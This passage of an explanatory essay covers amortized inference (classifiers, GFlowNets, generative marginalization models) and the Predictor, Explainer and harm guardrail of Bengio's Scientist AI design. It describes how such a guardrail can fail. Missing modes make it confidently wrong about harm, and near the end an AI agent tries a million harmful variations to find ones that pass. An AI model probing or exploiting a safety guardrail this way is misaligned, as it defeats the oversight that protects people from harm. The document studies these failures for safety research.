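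The theorems assume that the posterior and each theory's probability of harm are already known, but computing them requires the sums over theories and world states that make yes-or-no questions hard. Bengio and colleagues list estimating the posterior efficiently and correcting for errors in the estimates as open problems. They add that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. If the search misses a plausible theory that predicts harm, the bound may be too low, just as a sampler's estimate is too low when it misses a harmful region.

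## Networks trained to give the answer directly

Bounds and ratio estimates take new computation for every question. A neural network can do most of the computation in advance. People train it once on many questions, and it then answers each new one in a single pass, without sampling or summing. Researchers call this *amortized inference* because the computation used in training is spread over all the later answers.

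### Learning from labeled worlds

The simplest version trains an ordinary classifier on sampled worlds. Suppose we draw many states from the garden model and record whether the grass is wet and whether it is raining in each one. The network takes only whether the grass is wet as input and outputs a probability p of rain. Its loss on each example, called *cross-entropy*, is −log p if it is raining and −log(1 − p) if it isn't.

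It is raining in 57.6 percent of the wet-grass states, so with enough samples the average loss on them is

L(p) = −0.576·log p − 0.424·log(1 − p)

The slope of L is −0.576/p + 0.424/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.576. The same calculation shows that, for any question and context, the loss is lowest when the network outputs P(yes | context). Any other output raises the loss by the KL divergence from the correct yes-or-no distribution to the network's.

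The network never receives any information about the sprinkler, but its answer still takes the sprinkler into account because the sprinkler was on in the right proportion of the training samples. Training does the marginalization, but it needs enough samples to do so.

With 30 observed yes-or-no variables, there are about a billion contexts, and learning each one separately would take thousands of samples per context. A network may need far fewer samples if what it learns from some contexts also applies to others. The calculation above gives the best possible output, but it doesn't show that learning will carry over in this way, and a real network with limited data may not reach that output.

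Rare events are especially hard to learn this way. If harm has probability one in a million and the network's answer is one in a billion, the average loss is only 0.000006 nats above the minimum. Training may never correct an error that adds so little loss, even though the answer is a thousand times too low.

The network also needs a source of training samples. If a stuck Markov chain supplies only mostly-up states of a cold Ising grid, the network will learn to assign 100 percent probability to most spins being up. Training on real-world observations doesn't require a sampler, and the network learns how often things happen rather than what an energy function implies. But those observations need labels, which are available for questions such as whether it rained and rarely for questions such as whether a piece of advice harmed the person who followed it.

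Long training does not remove the hardness results either. Each answer still comes from a network of limited size, so the limits that apply to language models should apply here too.

### Flows through half-built states

A *GFlowNet*, short for generative flow network, learns from the energy function and needs no initial set of sampled worlds. It builds a state step by step, for example by choosing values for the garden's variables one at a time. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a liquid that enters at an empty starting state, splits at every choice and leaves through the complete states. Training aims to make the amount leaving through each complete state equal to that state's weight, exp(−E). The amount entering is then the sum of all the weights, which is Z.

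Suppose the network always sets the value of rain first, then the sprinkler, then the grass. In the garden example, 1.9811 units of flow enter, with 0.5766 going through "rain" and 1.4045 through "no rain". These two flows are the masses of the two sides. Dividing 0.5766 by 1.9811 gives the probability of rain, 0.29.

Training never adds up all the weights. It checks one step at a time, using a condition named after detailed balance in Markov chains:

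F(s) · P_forward(s′ | s) = F(s′) · P_backward(s | s′)

Here F(s) is the network's estimate of the flow through a partly built state s, P_forward is the probability of moving from s to s′, and P_backward is the share of the flow into s′ that comes from s. For a complete state, the known weight replaces F.

For example, suppose the network's estimate of the flow through "rain" is 0.8 and everything else is correct. When it is raining, the sprinkler is off with probability 0.609, so the left side of the equation is 0.487. The right side, the flow through "rain, sprinkler off", is 0.351. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides, and reducing it moves the estimate from 0.8 toward 0.577. The weights are known only at the complete states, so corrections begin there and spread back to the start over many updates.

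The flow through "rain" equals the total weight of the rainy states only because there is a single route to each state. If the network could choose the variables in any order, it could reach a rainy state by choosing the grass first, and that flow would bypass the state where only "rain" has been chosen. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which 4 units flow through a half-built state, but the complete states reachable from it have a total weight of 6. The other 2 units arrive by a different route.

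In the garden example, if all six orders are equally common, only a third of the liquid that ends in rainy states passes through "rain" as the first choice. Dividing that amount, 0.192 units, by Z would give a probability of 9.7 percent instead of 29 percent.

Their solution is a *state-conditional* flow. The network takes a half-built state as an additional input and treats it as a new starting point, from which liquid can reach only the states that complete it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the amount entering at this new start equals the mass downstream. For "rain" this is again 0.5766, whatever the order of the variables. They add that the probabilities computed from a trained network's estimates may not sum exactly to 1.

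They also say that GFlowNets replace one hard problem, moving a Markov chain between modes, with another, learning where the modes are. If the modes follow no pattern, so that finding some gives no clue to the others, they say training would be equally intractable. The single low-energy state hidden among 2³⁰⁰ others is an extreme case.

### One-pass marginals for chosen variables

*Generative marginalization models*, introduced in 2024, take a partly filled-in state and return its marginal probability in one pass. A special symbol marks each variable left open. A second output gives the probability of each value for the next variable, and training makes the two outputs consistent. In the garden example, P(wet grass) is 0.46 and P(rain | wet grass) is 0.58, so P(rain and wet grass) has to be their product, 0.26.

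In *Particle GFlowNets*, da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026) proved that these models, which researchers had regarded as distinct from GFlowNets, are a kind of GFlowNet. The proof first gives the network a fixed order for the variables. Only one route then leads to each partly built state, so the flow through that state equals the mass downstream. That mass depends on which variables have been filled in and with what values, but not on the order of the earlier choices. A single flow estimate can therefore be used for every order, and dividing it by the flow at the start gives the marginal. The condition that marginals and conditionals agree is equivalent to the detailed-balance condition.

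This connection led to a faster way to train GFlowNets. A standard GFlowNet builds each training object from nothing, so an object with 128 parts takes at least 128 network evaluations. The faster method keeps a batch of complete objects, removes a part from each and uses the network to pick a replacement, so the number of evaluations per update doesn't grow with the size of the object. Successive objects in each chain are similar, so the method starts afresh when a statistical check suggests that the individual chains are exploring too little.

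In one experiment, the networks learned to draw sets of up to 128 items from a collection of up to 256. The exact probability of each item appearing in a set was easy to compute, so da Silva and colleagues could compare it with the item's frequency in the networks' samples. The new method reached low errors sooner than a standard GFlowNet, and its advantage grew with the size of the sets. The advantage shrank in a regression problem where each weight took a lot of computation. Da Silva and colleagues also measured how quickly the networks found high-weight states during training, using Ising models with up to 900 spins and strings of up to 256 bits.

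These experiments are about the speed of training and search. A yes-or-no answer would depend on the accuracy of the marginals that a network gives in one pass, which the experiments don't measure.

One-pass marginals are also limited to statements that fix some variables and leave the rest open, such as "rain and wet grass". Finding the probability of "rain or wet grass" takes three marginals, because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The corresponding formula for "at least one of these 20 harms" has about a million terms. For "the last 150 days repeat the first 150", we would have to add up about 10⁴⁵ probabilities, one for each possible 150-day pattern.

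A network could instead take the proposition as an input. GFlowNets allow the weights to depend on extra information, so one could give every state where the answer is no a weight of zero. The flow at the start would then be Z_yes. But the network would have to generalize from the propositions used in training to new ones.

### A predictor for any statement

The 2026 version of the Scientist AI relies on this kind of generalization. Its Predictor, Q, takes a context x and a statement y in words and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true. Queries can combine statements with "and" and "not". The network can give a sensible answer for a statement that never occurred in training if it has learned what the statement's words mean.

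The target is the Bayesian posterior, obtained by conditioning a broad prior over causal models of the world on the data. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero if Q matches this posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy on worlds sampled from the posterior, minus its minimum value, would meet this requirement if training covered every query, but sampling those worlds is difficult.

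Labels are another difficulty, because most text is evidence only that somebody wrote something. The design therefore records an article's claim that a drug is safe as "this author wrote that the drug is safe", which is certainly true. Whether the drug is safe is a hidden variable with no label. To give the network something to learn from, the paper requires "the drug is safe" to be among the possible explanations for the author's claim. Training can then adjust the probability that the drug is safe according to how well its safety would explain that claim and everything else in the data.

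Because averaging over all such hidden statements is intractable, the design's second network, the *Explainer*, proposes a few that seem relevant. The Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages its answers over their possible truth values. For a single proposed statement z, this is the law of total probability:

P(y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x) · P(y | x, not z)

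In the garden example, the 58 percent probability of rain given wet grass was an average of this kind, with "the sprinkler is off" as z. Ten proposed statements have up to 1,024 combinations of truth values, so the system samples from them instead of going through them all.

### When averaging helps

The law of total probability holds for every z. A Predictor whose answers all came from one probability distribution would therefore give the same result whether the Explainer proposed something relevant, such as the sprinkler, something irrelevant, such as the price of copper, or nothing. Averaging can improve an answer only if the Predictor is incoherent and its conditional answers are more accurate than its direct one.

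Suppose the question is whether the plants in a greenhouse will freeze this week, and the Explainer proposes "the heater is broken". The correct probability that the heater is broken is 0.1. The plants freeze with probability 0.6 if the heater is broken and 0.01 if it isn't, so the correct answer is 0.069. The table shows four hypothetical Predictors.

| Predictor | Direct answer | P(broken) | P(freeze), broken | P(freeze), working | Averaged answer |
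|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.069 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.069 |
| Wrong only when asked directly | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.069 |
| Underestimates a broken heater's effect | 0.069 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Wrong directly and about the heater's condition | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.016 |

Averaging corrects the second Predictor, spoils a correct answer from the third and makes the fourth slightly worse.

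The second case is likely to be common. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture. A network may give an uncertain probability that the conjecture is true, yet reliably check each step of a proposed proof. The posterior already contains the answer, since the conjecture either follows from the axioms or doesn't, but the network lacks the computing power to find it in one pass. A good proof sketch breaks the question into easier ones. It is less obvious how to break down "Will this action hurt someone?", where the Explainer has to identify the right danger before the Predictor can assess it.

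The paper also describes a way to express a language model's predictions as statements. Given the beginning of a sentence, each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) has a corresponding statement, which is true if at least one completion starting with that token is true. The probabilities of these statements give the usual next-token distribution. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that a good Predictor loses none of a language model's ability to predict text.

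This works best for statements about what somebody wrote, because a text continues in only one way. But "The grass is wet" and "The grass is green" can both be true, so the probabilities for "wet" and "green" might add up to more than 1. The device also doesn't remove any sums. "The answer begins with 'no'" can be defined in one sentence, but its probability is still a sum over every text that begins that way, and the Predictor must have learned the result.

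### Answers that contradict one another

A network with one output for yes and another for no can normalize them, so that P(A) + P(not A) = 1. This guarantee applies only to a single wording of a question. "Someone will be hurt" and "Nobody will be hurt" are different inputs, and a network might give them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95, which sum to 0.97.

Normalizing the two outputs also does nothing to enforce relations between questions, such as

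P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

Suppose A is "this action will hurt someone" and B is "a child is nearby". A network might give 0.008 for A, 0.006 for "A and B" and 0.007 for "A and not B". The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 0.013. With a limit of 1 percent, a guardrail would approve the action if it used the direct answer for A and block it if it used the sum. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

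Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution. They recommend testing any implementation with paraphrases and translations, which should leave the answer unchanged, and with statements that contradict or imply one another. They also recommend comparing "X is true" with "someone claimed X", to check that the network hasn't confused what people say with what is true. Most of these tests need no labels, so developers can run them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

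No practical set of tests will catch every contradiction. If a network gives a long logical formula a probability of 0.5, that answer can be coherent only if the formula has a solution. A test that detected every incoherent answer could therefore be used to determine whether a formula has a solution, an NP-hard problem.

A network can pass every such test and still be wrong. If we changed the garden's energies to make rain very unlikely, the new model's exact answers would all agree with one another, but its probability of rain would be wrong for the original garden.

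### Missing explanations

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* distinguishes three kinds of errors in a learned posterior over theories. The network can give slightly inaccurate probabilities, which more training can reduce. It can include wrong theories, called spurious modes, which may make a guardrail too cautious. It can also be coherent yet leave out theories that deserve a high probability. Bengio considers these missing modes the serious danger, because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm.

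For example, suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 0.3 predicts harm with probability 0.5, while all the other theories predict it with probability 0.001. The correct probability of harm is about 15 percent. If the network gives the first theory a probability of one in a million, its answer is about 0.1 percent. Like the sampled estimates of harm in the previous section, this answer is too low because it leaves out a harmful possibility.

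Spurious modes are easier to find than missing ones. Developers can sample theories from the network, check them against the data and train the network to avoid the bad ones. Bengio points out that this doesn't work for missing modes, because the network almost never produces them. Here, only about one in a million sampled theories would be the missing one.

Whether a missing theory raises the training loss depends on where the training examples come from. If they came from the true posterior, 30 percent of them would involve the missing theory, and leaving it out would raise the average loss by about 3.5 nats. But if a GFlowNet trains only on theories it has generated, its loss can be practically zero because the flows agree at every step it visits, even though its estimate of Z is 30 percent too low. *GFlowNet Foundations* therefore recommends training on an exploratory mixture that includes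 places the network hasn't visited, especially those where it is uncertain.

Bengio also proposes exploration, and he suggests making sure the system considers every theory that people have written down. His prior gives more weight to theories with short descriptions, and citing a published paper takes far less space than spelling out a new theory. He argues that the system should then predict harm whenever a plausible human theory does, and that the only missing modes would be theories that people have also missed.

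That would be a real improvement over relying on the network's own samples. But the network would still have to give each theory the right probability, and a harm might result from known theories combined in a way that nobody has written about. Human theories are also unlikely to cover every detail of a particular situation, such as whether someone has left a ladder against the greenhouse door.

### Caution, abstention and the guardrail

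The goal in the 2026 paper is *epistemic caution*, which means that the Predictor should rarely be confident when the posterior isn't, though there is no claim that it will always be accurate. The definition uses a tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.02, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below 1 percent while the posterior's is above 2 percent, or above 99 percent while the posterior's is below 98 percent.

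Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such failures goes to zero as training continues. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes most of what one would want to know about missing modes, namely that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior's on nearly all the questions it will face. They also note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions.

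Rare failures can matter a lot when another AI system chooses the questions. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 100,000, an agent that tries a million harmful variations will find about ten that pass. The paper leaves adversarial queries outside its scope. Bengio (2025) said in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that people will have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail in this way.

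The talk also explains how the system could express doubt about an uncertain event. It is rarely certain whether an action will cause harm, but "The posterior probability of harm is below 1 percent" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed. The system could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and Bengio would allow the action only if the system is confident that the probability is below the limit.

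This rule is safe if the system can detect when it can't determine the answer. The rule doesn't make the question easier, because threshold questions are hard too. A cautious system might therefore have to answer "unknown" to many of the questions for which people most want a guardrail.

The guardrail in the 2026 design compares the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if the system withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by at least a threshold α. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example in *The Case for Scientist AI* of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps work, but it also predicts a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would cause harm,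 so the user gets no prediction.

Comparing log odds cancels the error when the Predictor underestimates the odds of harm by the same factor in both cases, just as shared factors cancel in the ratio of two masses. The error from a missing mode usually won't cancel. If the missing mode is the only way releasing the answer could cause harm, both predictions will be about equally low, and the guardrail will detect no increase.

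Log odds also reflect relative increases in risk more than absolute ones. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 nats. Raising it from 30 to 31 percent adds only 0.05 nats, though the absolute increase is 10,000 times as large. With α = 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that caused the first increase and release one that caused the second.

Small increases can also add up over many answers. If each of 100 answers adds 0.05 nats and the effects accumulate, the total is 5 nats, enough to raise a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5 percent. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole series of answers, but they say that designers must check or assume that the guardrail keeps the total below it. The comparison also treats silence as the safe option, and they say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky, as it might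 be in a medical emergency, need a separate analysis.

Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that repeatedly underestimates harm in a coordinated way. They argue that this is very unlikely because it would require many specific errors, and training never rewards the network for the consequences of its answers. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail makes 100 mistakes with each of them. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 percent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

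They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption because one missing mode could cause all 10,000 mistakes, for example if the Predictor has overlooked the theory that a certain style of advice harms vulnerable people. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

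Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact inference is intractable by saying that their accuracy guarantees hold in the limit of enough data and computation. Before that limit, they would rely on the Explainer, safety margins and abstention. The right size for the margins depends on the Predictor's error, and they leave measuring that error to future work. They also list as open problems approximating the posterior efficiently with calibrated uncertainty, testing epistemic caution in practice, and estimating the error in predictions of harm so that the guardrail can adjust its threshold.

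Neither the 2026 paper nor LawZero's summary of the design reports experiments with a trained Predictor. The paper suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on the new kind of data with the new objective. The full design requires training from scratch, but a fine-tuned model could provide early evidence on whether the approach makes reasoning more accurate and safer.
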